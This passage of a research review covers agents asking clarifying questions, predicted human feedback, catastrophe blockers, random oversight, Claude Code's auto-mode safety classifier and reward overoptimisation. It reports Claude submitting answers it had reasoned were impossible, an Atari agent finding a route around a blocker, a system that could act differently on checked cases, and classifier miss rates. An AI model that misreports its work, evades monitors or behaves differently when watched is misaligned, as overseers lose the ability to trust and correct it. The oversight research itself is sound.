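A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The falls are large partly because the agent must resolve every gap in a task. An agent that finds each of four gaps with an independent probability of 61% will find all four in only 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time. The solved rates therefore make the models look worse at noticing gaps than the recall figures do. They also don't measure how often ordinary requests have gaps, since Trinh and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where guessing fails.

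### How the agents went wrong

Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures, and each model family had its own pattern of failure. The GPT models asked the fewest questions, one or two per task, and mostly failed by reasoning confidently from a false premise. In one case, GPT-5.4 had to find users with mentorship badges but searched for users with any badge. In another, it wrote a query that used a column called "economic_resilience", even though the documentation stated that the column didn't exist.

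Gemini asked the most questions on database tasks, averaging 6.6 per task, but many were too broad to count. When it couldn't ask anyone, it often explored until it ran out of steps. It acted more readily when it could ask, though often wrongly.

Claude was better at noticing that something was missing than at acting on it. In some failures, it wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible, then submitted an answer anyway. In one category of failures on database tasks, it did this in 9 of 20 cases when it had no one to ask and in 8 of 20 when it had someone to ask, though these are small samples.

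To test whether a model can learn to ask better questions, Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, with reinforcement learning. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. After training on 120 tasks of one type, it asked better questions and solved more of 30 unseen tasks of the same type. It also improved on the other type, though by less, so it had learned something more general than which database terms tend to be vague.

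Part of what the model learned may be specific to the benchmark, because both types of task use the same simulated person and always contain gaps. In a task with four gaps, finding one is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 and a wasted question subtracts 0.1, so asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above about 15%. A model trained this way might pester a user whose request was already complete.

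Newer models do better. In a longer ranking by Trinh and colleagues, GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the software tasks and 27% of the database tasks, with an overall Ask-F1 of 53%. Later in 2026, Scale Labs, which publishes the benchmark's leaderboard, listed scores of 65.3 for GPT-6 Astra and 79.7 for the leader, Muse Wonder 1.0. Scale Labs doesn't say in its summary ranking whether these are solved rates or Ask-F1 scores, but either would be a clear improvement on GPT-5.5.

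### Weighing a question against a guess

HiL-Bench makes guessing useless, but most requests leave the agent a reasonable guess. It then has to compare the value of information with the trouble of asking. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, introduced REVOIR, which makes this comparison with a language model and no extra training. For an ambiguous question from a user, it works as follows:

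1. List five things the user might have meant. Give each a score for how well it fits the conversation so far, and rescale the scores into probabilities.
2. Draft an answer and rate it against each possible meaning. The average rating, weighted by the probabilities, is the value of answering now.
3. Draft five clarification questions. For each question, imagine the user's reply under each possible meaning, update the probabilities, draft a new answer and rate it. The average rating, minus the cost of the exchange, is the value of asking that question.
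4. If the user can correct a wrong answer, add to the value of answering now what the agent could expect to gain from the correction, minus its cost.
5. Ask the best question if it is worth more than answering now. Otherwise answer.

Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that they mean the 1947 film, with Edmund Gwenn, and a 40% chance that they mean the 1994 remake, with Richard Attenborough. A right answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one 0, and having to reply to a question takes away 0.1. Answering "Gwenn" has an expected value of 0.6, while asking which film they mean has an expected value of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the agent should ask.

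If the user can correct a wrong answer, answering first is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96. The agent should guess, because the user then has to reply only when the guess is wrong. This reasoning depends on mistakes doing little harm. If a wrong guess also did damage worth 0.5, guessing would be worth 0.76, and the agent should ask instead.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions, using a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the assistant. With one setting of the costs, REVOIR asked 5.2 questions per conversation when its answer was final. When the user could correct the answer, it asked 2.4 questions and received 1.2 corrections. A version that chose questions to reduce its uncertainty, regardless of their effect on the answer, asked 8.2 questions when its answer was final. When the user could correct it, that version asked 7.8 questions and received 1.5 corrections.

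The gain in accuracy was modest. With final answers, REVOIR scored 0.55 out of 1 at this setting, compared with 0.54 for the same model when it was only prompted to reason and ask when it saw fit. The model scored 0.49 when it answered directly and 0.62 when it was shown the correct answer and asked to rephrase it, so there wasn't much room to improve.

REVOIR had a clearer advantage in simulated cooking tasks, where users had unstated preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained for these tasks satisfied about 44% and asked five times as many questions. Even an agent that always asked scored about six percentage points lower than REVOIR.

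More thinking time did not have the same effect. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer without REVOIR, it asked very few questions, and they suspect it spent the time improving its answer. An assistant can also avoid asking by answering every possible meaning of the question. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the question about Santa by listing five actors from different versions of the story. Answers like this scored higher than those from any method that asked questions, because the scoring did not penalise length. This approach works for a fact about a film, but not for a task like booking a flight, because an agent can't book every flight the user might have meant.

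### Training a model to ask

REVOIR has to imagine many conversations before each decision. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, instead trained a model to ask good questions directly. Their method, CIGAsk, needs practice questions with known answers and labels showing which ones are ambiguous. The model tries each question several times, with GPT-4o playing the user, and reinforcement learning favours the attempts that earn more reward. The reward has three parts:

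- **The final answer** earns a score from 0 to 1 for how closely its words match the correct answer.
- **Each clarification question** earns credit for the information it brings in. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The credit is 0.3 × (log probability with the reply − log probability without it), within fixed limits.
- **The decision to ask** earns 0.3 if the original question was ambiguous and loses 0.3 if it was clear. Not asking loses 0.3 if the question was ambiguous and earns nothing if it was clear.

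One practice question asks for an "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for more context, and the simulated user only repeated the request. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019 and gave the right figure. If the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 60%, the model receives a reward of 0.3 × ln 3, or about 0.33, for its clarifying question.

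On a set of questions about financial tables, the 7-billion-parameter model's answer score rose from 0.581 to 0.795 after reinforcement learning. Before training, the model never asked for clarification. Afterward, it asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. But only about 16% of the questions are ambiguous, so at these rates about 61% of its requests would be unnecessary.

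Li and colleagues tested parts of the reward by removing them. Without the reward for deciding when to ask, the model asked about only 17% of the ambiguous questions. Without the credit for information, it still asked about 76% of them, but its answers after asking were worse (0.700 instead of 0.768). Training also went badly when the model being trained, instead of the frozen copy, estimated the probabilities. Li and colleagues attribute this to the measurement standard changing as the model learned. Each result comes from a single training run.

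Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used a similar reward to train a separate small model that monitors an agent's work and asks the user a question when something seems to be missing. The model being trained estimated the probabilities itself, and its reward rose steadily, so a frozen copy may not always be necessary.

Their work also shows that a simulated user can spoil the training by revealing the whole goal in reply to a vague question, which gives the model a high reward for asking vague questions. Deng and colleagues therefore trained with a strict simulated user that gave details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. Across five agents handling shop and airline requests, the small model raised the average success rate from 23.6% to about 27%, with 1.2 questions per task. For one agent, Qwen3-8B, the rate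 rose from 15.4% to 17.8%. It was only 18% when the agent had the user's full instructions from the start, so most of its failures had little to do with missing information.

### When the answer arrives

An agent can ask a good question too late. If it has spent 30 steps building a table from calendar quarters and the manager wanted financial ones, it has to discard most of that work. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this delay by removing a fact from each of 84 tasks and supplying it later, without the agent having to ask. They supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions they estimated the task should take.

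Their explanation is that a fact loses value as the agent commits itself. If C is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing fact, then

value of the answer now ≤ (1 − C) × value of the answer at the start.

The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The goal is what the agent should deliver, and the input is the data it should use.

| Task and missing fact | Known from the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
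|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools: goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Using software tools: input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Repairing code: goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Repairing code: input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the tool-use tasks, which take 6 to 20 actions, learning the goal helped a great deal early on but not at all after the halfway point. In code repair, an answer helped even when it came 90% of the way through. A likely reason is that code is easy to rewrite, whereas the formula assumes that the agent can't undo its work.

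Gulati and colleagues' full results don't support, as a general rule, their abstract's claim that clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. In a few cases, agents did slightly worse with a late answer than with none, but each row of the table covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so a difference of a few points may be chance.

In 300 further sessions, agents working on simulated office tasks could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues consider these questions too late when the goal is unclear, but an early answer about the goal had made no measurable difference on these tasks. The tasks were so hard that even agents given all the facts succeeded at most 29% of the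 time.

An answer is more useful early on, but HiL-Bench found that agents discover most gaps only by exploring. An agent can avoid much of this conflict by reading files and inspecting the database before it changes anything, since reading rarely commits it to an interpretation.

### Limiting interruptions

Even well-timed questions take up a person's attention, and several agents may be competing for it. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) studied *interruption budgets*, which cap the number of questions an agent may ask during a task. Eight language models handled shopping, retail, airline and telecom requests from simulated users, who gave details only when asked.

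Counting questions treats them all as equally tiresome, so Zhang and colleagues also had a language model rate how easy each one was to read (r, from 0 to 20) and how much it was worth asking (v, from 0 to 10). The attention cost of a question is

1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10).

A question about an unstated size preference might have r = 16 and v = 9, for a cost of 1.3. A request to confirm the user's only order might be just as easy to read but have v = 2, for a cost of 2.0.

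| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Task reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

These figures compare each budget with unlimited questions. The third column overstates how well the budgets work, because agents that never asked still earned about 35 points, compared with 49 for agents with unlimited questions. The last column counts only the points that questions added, and an agent limited to one question lost half of them. Questions beyond the third added about 1.8 points per unit of the user's attention, so a budget is better for a user who would give up more than about two points to save one unit.

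Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the cost by only 16%. The models also differed greatly in how much each question helped. On telecom tasks without a budget, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Models that gain more per question should have a larger budget.

An agent with a budget still has to choose which questions to drop. Zhang and colleagues had each model check its proposed questions against a record of everything the user had said, and block any whose answer it already had or could look up. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13% with little loss of reward. Without the record, the review did more harm than good because it removed useful questions along with useless ones.

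Asking fewer questions isn't always better. In the shopping tasks, users had an average of seven unstated requirements, and agents with no limit on questions discovered only 31% of them. In research tasks where users held back some of the clues, limits of one to eight questions reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%, and the loss of reward outweighed that reduction under the weighting Zhang and colleagues used.

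### How real people might answer

A program supplied the answers in all six experiments. The simulated person in HiL-Bench has one correct answer for each gap and gives it at once. A real manager may not have thought about which quarters to use until asked, or may leave out an important exception, as a participant in Cakmak and Thomaz's kitchen study did.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine members of their university to read finished conversations with a simulated user and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them as the user. Their judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. They accepted 64 of the 71 answers that the simulated user had accepted, but also 10 of the 18 it had rejected. People may therefore be easier to satisfy than the simulated user, which would make some of its corrections unnecessary.

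Zhang and colleagues had two annotators compare pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When the annotators saw a difference, they judged the conversation with the higher attention cost to be more tiring 75% of the time. Whether the questions were worth asking mattered most, while the number of words in them predicted the annotators' choices barely better than chance. But the people in both studies were reading someone else's conversation, and being interrupted at work may feel different.

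Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR with a simulated user who brushed off one question in five with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers when its first answer was final. As they raised the share of such replies, agents that relied on ordinary prompting gave worse answers, while REVOIR's answers stayed accurate. The test didn't include confident wrong replies, which could do more damage than dismissive ones because they mislead the agent.

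How much information users volunteer can change whether a technique helps or hurts. In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues allowed GPT-6 Astra one question and had it review that question against its record of the conversation. The review raised the task reward by 11.7 points when simulated users disclosed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the tests' original instructions. Zhang and colleagues say nobody knows which is closer to how real people behave, and recommend testing agents with both.

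## Predicting the teacher's answer instead of asking

Researchers used programs to simulate the user in those tests because asking real people thousands of questions would be slow and expensive. A learner in use has the same problem. When it doesn't ask, it can use *predicted feedback*, the output of its feedback model. The most common kind is the score from a reward model trained on people's comparisons, but a learner can also predict a correction, a veto or a permission.

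The designer first has to decide which answer the model should predict. Suppose the household robot is about to clean the bathroom tiles with bleach. Its owner, who is late for work, would say yes. After reading the label and remembering what bleach did to the coloured grout in the last flat, the owner would say no. A professional cleaner would allow it, but only diluted and with the window open. A predictor can therefore aim at any of three targets:

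- what this teacher would say now, haste and mistakes included;
- what this teacher would say after long thought;
- what a careful judge ought to say, whether or not this teacher would agree.

Ordinary feedback records contain only what people said at the time. A designer who wants the answers people give after reflection has to collect some of them separately, and one who wants correct answers needs another authority, such as an expert or a set of rules.

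### Using a prediction to set the size of a step

In the least risky design, the prediction only adjusts how strongly the learner responds to a real answer. Celemin's COACH (COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans), described in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2019), works this way. It is unrelated to the COACH of MacGlashan and colleagues. Celemin's method suits actions that are quantities, such as a steering angle or the pressure on a mop. The teacher says only "more" (h = +1) or "less" (h = −1), which is easy but doesn't specify how much.

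COACH fills the gap with a model H(s) of the correction it expects in state s. In the simplest case, with a single state, each correction has two effects:

1. The prediction H moves towards the correction by β × (h − H), where β is a learning rate.
2. The action changes in the direction the teacher gave, by |H| × e, where e is a fixed step size.

Suppose β is 0.3 and H starts at zero. If the owner says "press harder" three times, the pressure rises by 0.30e, then 0.51e, then 0.66e. If the owner then says "softer", H drops to 0.16 and the pressure falls by only 0.16e. The robot takes large steps while the corrections agree and small ones when they start to alternate, usually because the pressure is close to right.

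If the teacher is silent, nothing changes, so a bad prediction can slow learning but can't teach the robot anything by itself. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues dropped the feedback model from their neural-network version, which instead stores past corrections and trains on them repeatedly. *Human / AI Interaction Loop Training* (Navidi, 2020) kept a feedback predictor and added a constant to the learning rate so that the rate never falls to zero.

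### A blocker that imitates vetoes

Predicting the teacher's answer is riskier when the prediction replaces the teacher. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested such a replacement. A person first watched an agent play Atari games and blocked every catastrophic action before it happened, substituting a safe action and giving the agent a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the *blocker*, on the record of what the person had and hadn't blocked, and it permanently took over the person's role.

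Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose events to treat as catastrophes. In Pong the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders the agent must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. A player can avoid all of these at the last moment, so the human overseers had to recognise danger but didn't need to play well. Two of the researchers did this job for 4.5 hours with the game slowed down. The blocker then replaced them for 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

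Missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a harmless move, so Saunders and colleagues had the blocker veto anything that looked even slightly dangerous. They could then gradually make it less strict until the agent could learn the game.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with, including one that had learned to seek out the forbidden zone. Agents that received penalties but no blocking never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot what it had learned from the penalties. Long after it had mastered the game, its probability of making the forbidden move still varied between one in a billion and 30%.

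The blocker worked less well in Road Runner. Its final version reduced deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, but an earlier version failed. In this game, a player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level and earns more points there than on the second. The earlier blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another, running along the top of the screen to the corner and waiting for the coyote. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The blocker had learned to predict the labels its overseers gave on the spot, including the mistaken ones. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the labels of the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

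Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human time a blocker takes:

human time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes the blocker needs to see.

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. It was this short because a new agent makes mistakes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it tried to enter only about once in 100,000 observations, and at that rate the same 120 examples would take 110 days. A blocker therefore takes longer to train when the agent is safer. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers estimated that someone would have to watch for at least a year.

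They suggested having the agent look for catastrophes early, or calling the person only when the agent nears unfamiliar territory. The rule for calling would then have to detect every new kind of danger, which is as hard as detecting unfamiliar situations in general. A follow-up, *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), tried agents that learn to predict the effects of their actions. Blockers trained on these agents' behaviour were on average 20% more accurate than those trained on the behaviour of ordinary trial-and-error agents. But accuracy is a weak test, because in Pong, where one action in 166 is catastrophic, a blocker that never blocks anything would be right 99.4% of the time.

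### Predicting slow answers from quick ones

An overseer can veto a move in Pong in under a second, but a person may need hours to check a lecture for errors, and few developers can afford many such answers. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues tried to predict slow judgements from a few slow answers and many quick ones.

More than 800 people made about 25,000 judgements on two tasks. In one, they judged comparisons, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. They gave a probability within 15 seconds, could revise it during the next minute, and then had three more minutes for a final answer. In the other, they judged whether a politician's statement was true, with up to eight minutes and a search engine. A program then had to predict people's final probabilities. In one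 version it could train on all the other final answers, and in another on only 3% of them, with quick answers for the rest.

The table gives the mean squared difference between the predicted and the actual probability, so lower is better.

| Prediction | Estimates, all slow answers | Estimates, 3% of them | Politics, all slow answers | Politics, 3% of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
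| Best learning method | 0.098 | 0.112 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| The correct answer, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

The gain was small. An error of 0.138 means that the prediction was typically off by 37 percentage points. The best method reduced this from 37 to 31 points on the estimates, and from 37 to 35 on the political statements. Replacing most of the slow answers with quick ones kept around two thirds of the gain on the estimates. This is only weak evidence that quick answers can replace slow ones, because people's final answers differed less from their first ones than the researchers had hoped.

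Evans and colleagues call their dataset problematic. Most people answered only a handful of questions, so differences in skill were hard to tell from noise. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the programs of 2018 to learn which ones people find hard. The method that did best overall relied on other people's answers to the same question and ignored the question's wording and who was answering. The programs usually couldn't use the person's own quick answer, because the researchers had removed four out of five of the quick answers that went with the answers being predicted.

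In the last row of the table, a program that always gave the correct answer with full confidence predicted people's considered answers worse than one that always predicted 50%. Even after several minutes of thought, people are often unsure and sometimes wrong. Designers should therefore decide whether they want a predictor to give correct answers or to match people's answers, and score it against that target.

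### Sending only the hard cases to people

Language models now know enough to label many cases themselves, which leaves people free to label the rest. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues call this *hybridization*: each case goes to a person or an AI rater, depending on which is likely to judge it better. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, applied the idea to comparisons between two responses:

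1. A general-purpose language model labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those labels, then scores the responses in the same pairs.
3. For each pair, the program subtracts the score of the response labelled worse from the score of the one labelled better.
4. If the difference is large and positive, the label fits the general pattern and the program keeps it. If the difference is strongly negative, the program reverses the label. People label doubtful pairs in between, and the process repeats.

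For example, if the differences were +4, −0.3 and −5, the program might keep the first label, ask a person about the second and reverse the third. On two public datasets, one of conversations and one of summaries, this method produced labels as accurate as those from full human labelling, with 6% to 7% of the human work.

If the language model always misreads what the user wants in one respect, the reward model learns the same misreading, and the wrong labels have large positive differences. To guard against this, Xu and colleagues have a person check a few of the most confident labels, fewer than 0.1% of the data. For 100,000 pairs, that is at most 100 checks. These would reveal a widespread misunderstanding, but even 100 checks would miss an error affecting 1% of the confident labels 37% of the time.

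*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines the bias as any gap between the probability that the model prefers a response and the probability that people do. Collecting more model labels doesn't narrow this gap. If 60% of people prefer the shorter summary and the model picks it 75% of the time, a million model labels will only give a more precise estimate of the 75%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tries to narrow the gap by showing the labelling models similar pairs that people have already labelled, and by combining the votes of several models.

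A model's stated confidence is one way to judge which cases are hard, but the evidence on it is mixed. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), a study of clinical trial protocols, experts confirmed 35 of the 40 labels in which the model was least confident and all 24 of a random sample of the others. This fits the idea that errors are more likely when confidence is low, but the samples are too small to settle the question.

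Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, found that a language model's confidence was misleading. The model read descriptions of weighted three-sided dice and predicted the results of 100 rolls. When the description gave no information, the model's average confidence was 91 out of 100 and its error was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 2. When the description was highly informative, its error fell to 0.007, but its confidence also fell, to 15.

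Lail also separates a judge's ignorance from real disagreement among experts, which more labels can't remove. The method counts the judge's prediction as a certain number of labels, then adds the number of real labels the item has. If a prediction counts as five labels, an item with ten real labels has a total of 15 and an item with none has five, so the second item is the better one to send to an expert.

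Lail compared ways of choosing a tenth of 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, to send for more labels. Choosing by ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, while choosing by total uncertainty, which includes disagreement, removed 8.2. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3, which is not clearly different from the result for ignorance. The judge was about equally reliable on every pair, so little besides the number of labels mattered.

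The threshold for sending a case to a person should depend on the cost of an error. For content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) estimates the probability that a model's decision is correct and weighs the cost of an error against the cost of a review. If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, a person should review every case with more than a 5% chance of error.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes two methods, Trust or Escalate and SCOPE, that guarantee how often the model's verdicts agree with people's, counting only the verdicts it is allowed to give alone. This is more useful than KnowNo's guarantee, which is an average over all tasks.

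But better labels don't necessarily produce a better learner. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) points out that HyPER, which predicts the best mixture of human and model labels, was tested on reward models and on picking the best of several responses. It is still unclear whether HyPER keeps its advantage when a language model trains on the labels.

### Consulting a person at random

All these rules send people the cases that look hard, so people may never see a case that looks easy but that the system gets wrong. Choosing cases at random gives every case some chance of being checked. Paul Christiano proposed this in *Human in counterfactual loop*. Each time the system needs a decision from a person, it predicts what the person would say if asked and acts on that prediction. With a small probability p, it also sends the case to a person, whose answer may arrive long after the system has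 acted.

The system must not be able to predict the coin flip, or it could treat the cases that people check differently from the rest. Christiano's post *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that the checked cases are a fair sample of the system's real work, so good behaviour on them is evidence of good behaviour everywhere.

With p = 1/1000, the number of questions falls a thousandfold, and the person can use some of the time saved to think longer about each one. In an eight-hour day, someone who had to make 100,000 decisions would have 0.3 seconds for each, but nearly five minutes for each if they saw only 100 of them. The predictor can then learn what the person would say after thinking, and give that answer in a fraction of a second. Christiano argues that with a very good predictor this could be better than having the person make every decision.

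The drawback is that errors take longer to notice. Suppose a misunderstanding leads the system to make the same bad decision repeatedly. If each instance has a probability p = 1/1000 of reaching the person, an average of 999 pass unchecked before one does. Christiano's *Handling adversarial errors* makes the calculation for p = 1/100, where what the learner sees as one mistake is 99 unchecked bad decisions followed by one that is corrected. A mathematical guarantee of "at most ten mistakes" would allow about 1,000 bad decisions at that rate, and about 10,000 at p = 1/1000.

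Whether this matters depends on the harm each decision can do. Suppose there are N decisions, a question costs q, and the system starts with k misunderstandings, each of which one correction will fix. If each bad decision does harm d, the expected cost is roughly

pNq + kd/p,

which is lowest at p = √(kd/(Nq)). With a million decisions, questions that cost $1 and ten misunderstandings, a harm of 10 cents makes p = 1/1000 the best choice, at a total cost of about $2,000. If the harm is $1,000, the system should ask about one decision in ten, and the total rises to $200,000.

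Random consultation gives an unbiased estimate of how often the predictor is wrong, corrects common errors that each do little harm, and keeps the predictor up to date as the person's views or the work change. It is a poor way to find rare errors, because at p = 1/1000 a misunderstanding that affects one decision in 10,000 will take an average of ten million decisions to reach a person. It also can't reliably prevent a disaster, because a fatal decision has only a one in a thousand chance of reaching the person, and even then the answer may come too late. Christiano thought it would be more effective to direct attention to the cases most likely to be surprising than to rely on chance alone.

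### Approving an agent's commands

Since August 2026, predicted approval has been on by default for many programmers. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. In *auto mode*, a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for new sessions on several individual and team plans.

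Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that may read files and edit those in its own project without a check. A language model checks other actions, such as shell commands. It is given the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. It compares each action with more than twenty rules, on matters such as mass deletion and switching off logs, and with a list of exceptions, then checks whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to delete branches on a remote server. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

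The classifier is meant mainly to give the answer a careful judge ought to give, not to predict what the user would click. Predicting clicks would be of little use. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, so a program that approved everything would match them 97% of the time and never stop anything. Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests that they read some requests more closely than others.

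The user's wishes affect the classifier's decision only through what the user authorised, and the classifier is weakest at judging this. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's figures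 for the cases where the two disagreed allow a full breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so they would have added very little as a second check. Their refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

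The study is good evidence that people who approve a stream of routine prompts miss most of the obviously dangerous ones, and that a classifier can do far better under those conditions. It doesn't compare the classifier with a careful reviewer, or with a programmer whose own files are at risk, since the testers had no project of their own to lose. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the study also didn't test cases that depend on what the user meant. The decline over a session looks like fatigue, but the testers who saw 50 prompts may have differed from the others in other ways. The company that ran the comparison also sells the product.

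The study doesn't report a false alarm rate either. In a separate test on 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, there would be about 40 false alarms for each dangerous action caught. This is tolerable only because a blocked agent can usually find another way without interrupting anyone.

Records of real use are consistent with the experiment, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is less certain because users chose the mode themselves and may have used each for different work, and because a language model graded the harm.

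The programmer Simon Willison accepted that a classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but noted that this one would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands (Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems. Its engineers wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every command carefully.

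Christiano had suggested testing such cases by recording the circumstances of a decision, having people deliberate on it at length, and checking whether the machine or a person on the spot better predicts their conclusion. Anthropic's experiment is similar, but its commands were so plainly dangerous that nobody needed to deliberate. A version with ambiguous commands, judged afterwards by the people whose projects they affected, would test the classifier on the kind of case where it makes most of its mistakes.

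## Errors in the model of the teacher

A feedback model can be wrong because it has too little data. If the household robot's owner has never rated using bleach on coloured grout, the model may score it far too high, and a few ratings would correct this. A model can also be wrong because it assumes the wrong kind of teacher, and more data can then make the error worse. For example, if the robot treats silence as approval while its owner is away, it grows more confident in a false rating the longer the owner is gone.

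### Why optimisation finds overestimates

Suppose the robot considers many plans for tidying the kitchen and carries out the one with the highest predicted rating. Each prediction is the plan's true worth plus an error, and the errors average zero. A plan can come top because it is good or because its error is large and positive, and usually both are partly true. If worth and error are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, a plan with predicted score x has an expected true worth of

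x × variance of worth / (variance of worth + variance of error),

a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When the two variances are equal, half of the winning score is error. The model is unbiased about any plan picked in advance, and the bias comes from choosing the highest score.

This effect is disappointing but not harmful, because the winning plan's true worth still rises as the robot considers more plans. The harm comes from large errors about unfamiliar plans. Suppose the model scores ordinary plans perfectly, but one plan in 1,000 is a kind the owner has never rated, such as hiding the dirty dishes in the oven. The model scores such a plan 5, but its true worth is −2. The table compares this case with the noisy one. The worth of ordinary plans has a standard deviation of 1, as do the errors in the noisy case.

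| Plans considered | Noisy scores: winning score | Noisy scores: true worth of the winner | Rare bad plans: true worth of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | −2.0 |

In the last column, a wider search helps until it becomes likely to include a bad plan. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, though it searches more gradually. Each update makes high-scoring behaviour more common, including behaviour the model overrates, and takes the learner further from the situations its teacher has judged.

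### Measuring the decline

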